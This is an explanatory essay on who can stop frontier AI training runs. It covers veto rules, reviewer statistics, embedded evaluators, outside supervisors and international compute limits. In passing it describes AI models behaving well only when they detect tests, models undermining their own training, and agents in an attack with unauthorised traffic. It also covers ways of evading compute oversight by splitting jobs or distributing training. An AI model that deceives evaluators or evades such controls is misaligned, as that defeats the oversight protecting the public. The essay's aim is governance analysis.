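The head of an AI developer could quietly assign thousands of chips to AI agents that plan cyberattacks, or train a model that secretly obeys him and sell it to the government. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share information about how they use compute, and that several independent parties have access to the most capable systems. If large uses of compute also needed several people's approval, a leader would have to persuade or deceive all of them.

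The paper describes a future risk. Musk's decision to send Tesla's chips to X is a much milder case, but it shows how easily a leader can move compute when nobody else has to agree.

More veto holders can also catch honest mistakes. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a rocket launch, where controllers ask each station in turn and any one of them can hold the rocket by answering "no-go", without having to win an argument first.

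### Mistaken and self-interested objections

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a problem with decisions of this kind in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people each judge, sometimes wrongly, whether an action would do more good than harm, and any of them can take it alone. The action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic person favours it, so a larger group will take more harmful actions by mistake.

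The same thing happens in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. The most pessimistic person then decides, and a larger group blocks more good projects. The three philosophers suggest that people in this position compare their evidence, follow a group decision, or at least take the others' disagreement seriously.

Vetoes also attract people who want to obstruct a decision for their own reasons. In the Polish parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, so a foreign government that wanted to paralyse the country needed to bribe only one deputy. A competitor that wanted to delay a training run would likewise need to influence only one person if a single objection could block it.

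Even an honest reviewer may object too often if the penalties are one-sided. A reviewer may lose their career for approving a dangerous run, but may never learn that a run they blocked was safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about surgeons, who can keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. They want reviews to judge whether a decision was reasonable given the evidence available, not whether it turned out well.

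### Five reviewers

Suppose five people review every large training run before it starts. Each judges independently, objecting to 10% of safe runs and recognising 60% of dangerous ones. The table shows how often they stop a run.

| Objections needed to stop a run | Safe runs stopped | Dangerous runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99% |
| 2 | 8% | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 8% |

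All five reviewers approve a safe run 59% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself five times), so at least one objects 41% of the time. All five miss a dangerous run only 1% of the time. A single reviewer would stop 10% of safe runs and 60% of dangerous ones. Five reviewers with a three-objection rule would stop fewer safe runs and more dangerous ones than a single reviewer.

The best rule depends on how common dangerous runs are and how much harm they do. If 5 out of 100 planned runs are dangerous, requiring two objections to stop a run blocks about eight safe runs, while requiring only one blocks about 39. The one-objection rule blocks only 0.4 more dangerous runs on average, which works out to about 81 additional safe runs blocked for each additional dangerous one. Requiring two objections instead of three blocks only about six additional safe runs for each additional dangerous one.

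In the earlier example, pausing all training and research for a month cost the developer at least $1.2 billion in chip costs. Eighty-one mistakes of that size would cost about $97 billion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each dangerous run did that much harm, the one-objection rule would be worth its cost. If most did far less, it would be better to require two or three objections.

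### Shared evidence and pressure

Real reviewers would probably read the same test results, so they would all miss any danger the tests missed. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could mislead everyone who relies on that test. Reviewers may also keep quiet because they fear for their jobs or don't want to delay colleagues. The next table adjusts the example for these problems.

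| How the reviewers behave | Safe runs stopped: 1 objection / 3 objections | Dangerous runs stopped: 1 objection / 3 objections |
|---|---|---|
| They judge independently | 41% / 1% | 99% / 68% |
| On half of the runs they all give the same verdict | 25% / 5% | 79% / 64% |
| They always give the same verdict | 10% / 10% | 60% / 60% |
| They judge independently, but each keeps half of their objections quiet | 23% / 0.1% | 83% / 16% |

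If five reviewers always agree, they do no better than one. Pressure on reviewers does the most damage when it takes three objections to stop a training run, because several people then have to speak up about the same run. For a three-objection rule to work, a company would have to protect its reviewers from pressure, for example by letting them vote in secret. It could also give them different evidence, with one team testing the model and another inspecting how the company trained it.

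A developer could combine the rules by letting one objection pause a run for three days and requiring three to keep it stopped. Reviewers would still delay 41% of safe runs, but only briefly. If more tests during the pause raised each reviewer's chance of recognising a dangerous run from 60% to 80%, three or more would object to 94% of dangerous runs. The hearing and the final order in the FRONTIER Act divide the process similarly, although the Commerce Secretary makes both decisions.

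### One developer's halt and its competitors

Adding reviewers at one company doesn't stop dangerous runs at others. Suppose five developers could each train the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 60% chance of recognising the danger and holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 8%. If one developer uses five independent reviewers, each with that same 60% chance, and lets any one of them block the run, the chance that all five developers hold back rises to 13%. If all five developers do this, it rises to 95%.

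A single developer's review could be more useful than it is in the example if the first developer published evidence of the danger, because the others would then be more likely to recognise it too.

Amodei wrote his September 2026 essay with this problem in mind. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He thought that slowing down for even a year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could now use the time to study models that deceive people and carry out attacks. He considered a pause much less useful in 2023, when models could do little of either.

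He was not proposing to stop training. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

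Sam Altman agreed about the pace and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's alternative would not limit training. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

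Governments were less welcoming. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The US and China did agree in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit anyone's training.

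In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

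In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks China is far enough behind that competition is a weak objection to a pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company, which would show whether his objection is mainly about competitors. Mowshowitz also found no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely.

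The competitive argument is strongest against a long halt by one developer. It is weaker against a short one, such as the 11-day pause that OpenAI ended on 1 October 2026, because a delay of days gives competitors little time to catch up. It also does not justify leaving the decision to one chief executive, because several people can weigh the competition as well as one can. Developers have an interest in making the argument because it excuses them from stopping.

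A conditional agreement could remove part of the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, as many treaties do. The first company to sign would then give up nothing until enough of its competitors had joined.

### What each proposal would change

The main proposals give very different amounts of power to the people they add.

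| Proposal | Who could stop a run | How the stop would end | Whether anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two or more people | Anyone whose signature the rules require | The missing person signs | No known case for frontier training runs |
| Compute logs | Nobody, because a log only supplies information | No stop to end | In part, inside OpenAI and under a former US reporting rule |
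| Evaluators inside companies | Nobody outside the company | No stop to end | At Anthropic and OpenAI since 2026 |
| An outside supervisor | A person who does not report to the chief executive | It lapses unless an independent body extends it | In banking, but not at frontier developers |
| International limits on compute | Regulators or an international agency | They approve the run or raise the limit | In nuclear and chemical arms control, but not for AI training |

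### Two signatures and a compute log

A developer could adopt a two-signature rule now, for example by requiring both its chief scientist and a safety officer to approve any training run above a certain size. But if the chief executive could dismiss either of them, the second signature would add little protection against the chief executive. A signature from a director whom the chief executive cannot remove would add more.

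Rosenbacke and colleagues propose "two keys" for irreversible decisions, such as letting an AI system act faster than a person could respond. They also propose recording who supplied the evidence for each important decision, who challenged it and who made it. One named person would be accountable for approving a decision, but more than one person could say no. An outside supervisor would read the full record, but challengers' names would be kept from the public so that junior staff could object without being punished.

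A leader could get around a size limit by dividing the work. If a company requires two signatures for any project that uses more than 5% of its chips, they could split a 12% project into three jobs of 4% each. A log of every large job, with the names of the people who requested and approved it, would let colleagues or auditors notice that the three belong together.

OpenAI's Control Room already identifies each research job. Its records could become a compute log if people outside the team running the jobs could read them and the leadership could not quietly edit them. From October 2023 to January 2025, President Biden's reporting rule gave the US government some similar information about training runs of more than 10^26 operations, but it did not let officials refuse a run.

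Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would add a regulator to those who sign off on a frontier training run. Companies would at first tell the government about a planned run, and later submit a risk assessment. In time they might need the regulator's approval, as researchers already do for some dangerous biological experiments. The run could not start until the regulator approved it, so a slow or understaffed regulator could block it without finding any danger.

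Belfield also wants large data centres to send auditors anonymised reports of how they use their chips. In one version, the auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but doesn't see the work, which protects the developer's secrets.

### Evaluators with access but no veto

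Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That is too late for some dangers, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm while the developer is still using it internally, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. (Apollo Research sells and performs such evaluations, so it has an interest in the argument.)

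In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They cannot see custom
 data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings. It can remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

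Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval first, although Anthropic says it may expand publication rights later.

OpenAI has moved more slowly towards this kind of access. For its pilot review in July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and staff accompanied them on site. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

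On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or that of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This time the evaluators may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

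Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. It thinks evaluators need expertise, financial independence, enough access, and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike a bank regulator, however, METR cannot order Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters raises concerns about the evaluators' independence.

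Evaluators can still influence people who do have power. A finding by METR could persuade Anthropic's trustees to replace directors or give a state attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. Evaluators would have more influence if a law required them to report imminent dangers to an official who could stop a run, as the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to do.

### A supervisor who can stop a run

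In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving a team inside each frontier developer a power that evaluators lack. The team could stop training runs above a stated size, the release of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. Its head would not report to the chief executive. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would pay the team from it, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly.

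A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, but only the independent body could extend it, and the developer would have the right to a fast appeal. The paper leaves the length of the stop and the evidence needed to impose it to a later contract.

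No frontier developer has accepted such a supervisor. The closest precedent is in banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their joint clearing house inspect members that were the subject of rumours, and suspend or expel any that failed. Government supervision later replaced this arrangement.

Banking also shows that a supervisor may fail to use its strongest powers. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its most severe measures, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. To make such a failure easier to see, the supervisor at a developer would have to record its decisions not to act as well as its orders to stop.

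The contract would be weakest when a developer stood to lose a run worth billions of dollars, because the developer could withdraw or move the work to a company that had not signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and think lasting supervision will need a law. Until then, investors and cloud companies could make the contract a condition of providing money or chips, although the earlier contracts with Anthropic give its suppliers little room to add that condition now.

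They also set a test for anyone who claims that a developer is under control. The claim should include four things:

- a named person who decides;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect;
- a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them;
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest admission that nobody has.

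OpenAI's earlier pauses, in August, meet only part of this standard. OpenAI gave dates and stopped work, but it did not name who made the decision. METR's placement inside Anthropic has a date and a known number of staff, but METR has no power to stop work. The FRONTIER Act would identify the official who decides, but there would be no stop to cite until a Secretary had issued an order or tested the procedure.

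Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer counting changed decisions to counting stops, because frequent stops could mean either careful supervision or careless work beforehand. A company could still game the test by naming a powerless employee or arranging an easy trial of its stop. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

They would also have each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. A growing gap would be a warning but wouldn't prove danger. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from the agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its importance until after an audit in July, so nobody with a veto had a good reason to use it during those two months.

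### International limits on compute

An international limit, unlike a halt by one company, would apply to all developers at once. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop training runs that use more than an agreed amount of computing. Governments would track chips from factory to data centre, license their sale and inspect how owners use them. Chip makers could also build in limits on the number of operations a chip will perform.

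An expert panel would revise the threshold regularly, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and a fixed limit would slowly become too generous. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly changes to the chips, are not ready to use.

Under a related idea called offline licensing, each chip would work only while it held a valid licence, which an authority would have to renew periodically. If the authority did nothing, the chip would stop. This would make a pause very easy to impose, but it would also give whoever controls the licences power over every licensed chip, the kind of concentration that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Requiring several countries to agree before the authority could refuse renewals would reduce that danger, but any one of them could then block a necessary pause.

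Belfield would combine national approval of training runs with an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that checks how governments apply their rules. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. A government could end the restriction by adopting the rules and passing inspection. China might regard this as another American export control, and the scheme would be hard to apply to a country that makes its own chips.

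### Training across many small sites

Most of these limits depend on frontier training needing a few enormous data centres, which governments can find by their size and electricity use. Researchers have been reducing that need through distributed training. Chips ordinarily exchange data constantly over very fast connections during training. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites compress and combine the changes to their copies. The sites exchange so much less data that an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

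*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a wealthy developer that hides a training run by dividing it among sites too small to require registration under a proposed rule. In the simulation, the developer could exceed the thresholds in existing and proposed laws, although training would cost more than in one large data centre. Governments would have trouble detecting the run from internet traffic, because the connections would be slow enough to resemble ordinary use.

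The result is less certain for the largest models. Rahman extrapolated efficiency figures from published experiments to much larger runs, and the biggest published run of this kind used about a hundredth of the compute he expects to be feasible. He also assumed the developer would have enough good training data. Belfield had already written in 2024 that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for his proposals.

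Rahman recommends that governments register chips by memory as well as speed, reward whistleblowers and let inspectors visit suspected sites, rather than give up on limiting compute. He argues that together these measures would let governments monitor distributed training again. A registry works particularly well because a distributed run needs more chips in total, so more would be missing from the official count.

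A hidden run would also need people to buy the chips, rent the buildings and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. For now, splitting a run this way mostly makes it more expensive, so developers have little reason to do it unless a law would otherwise stop them.
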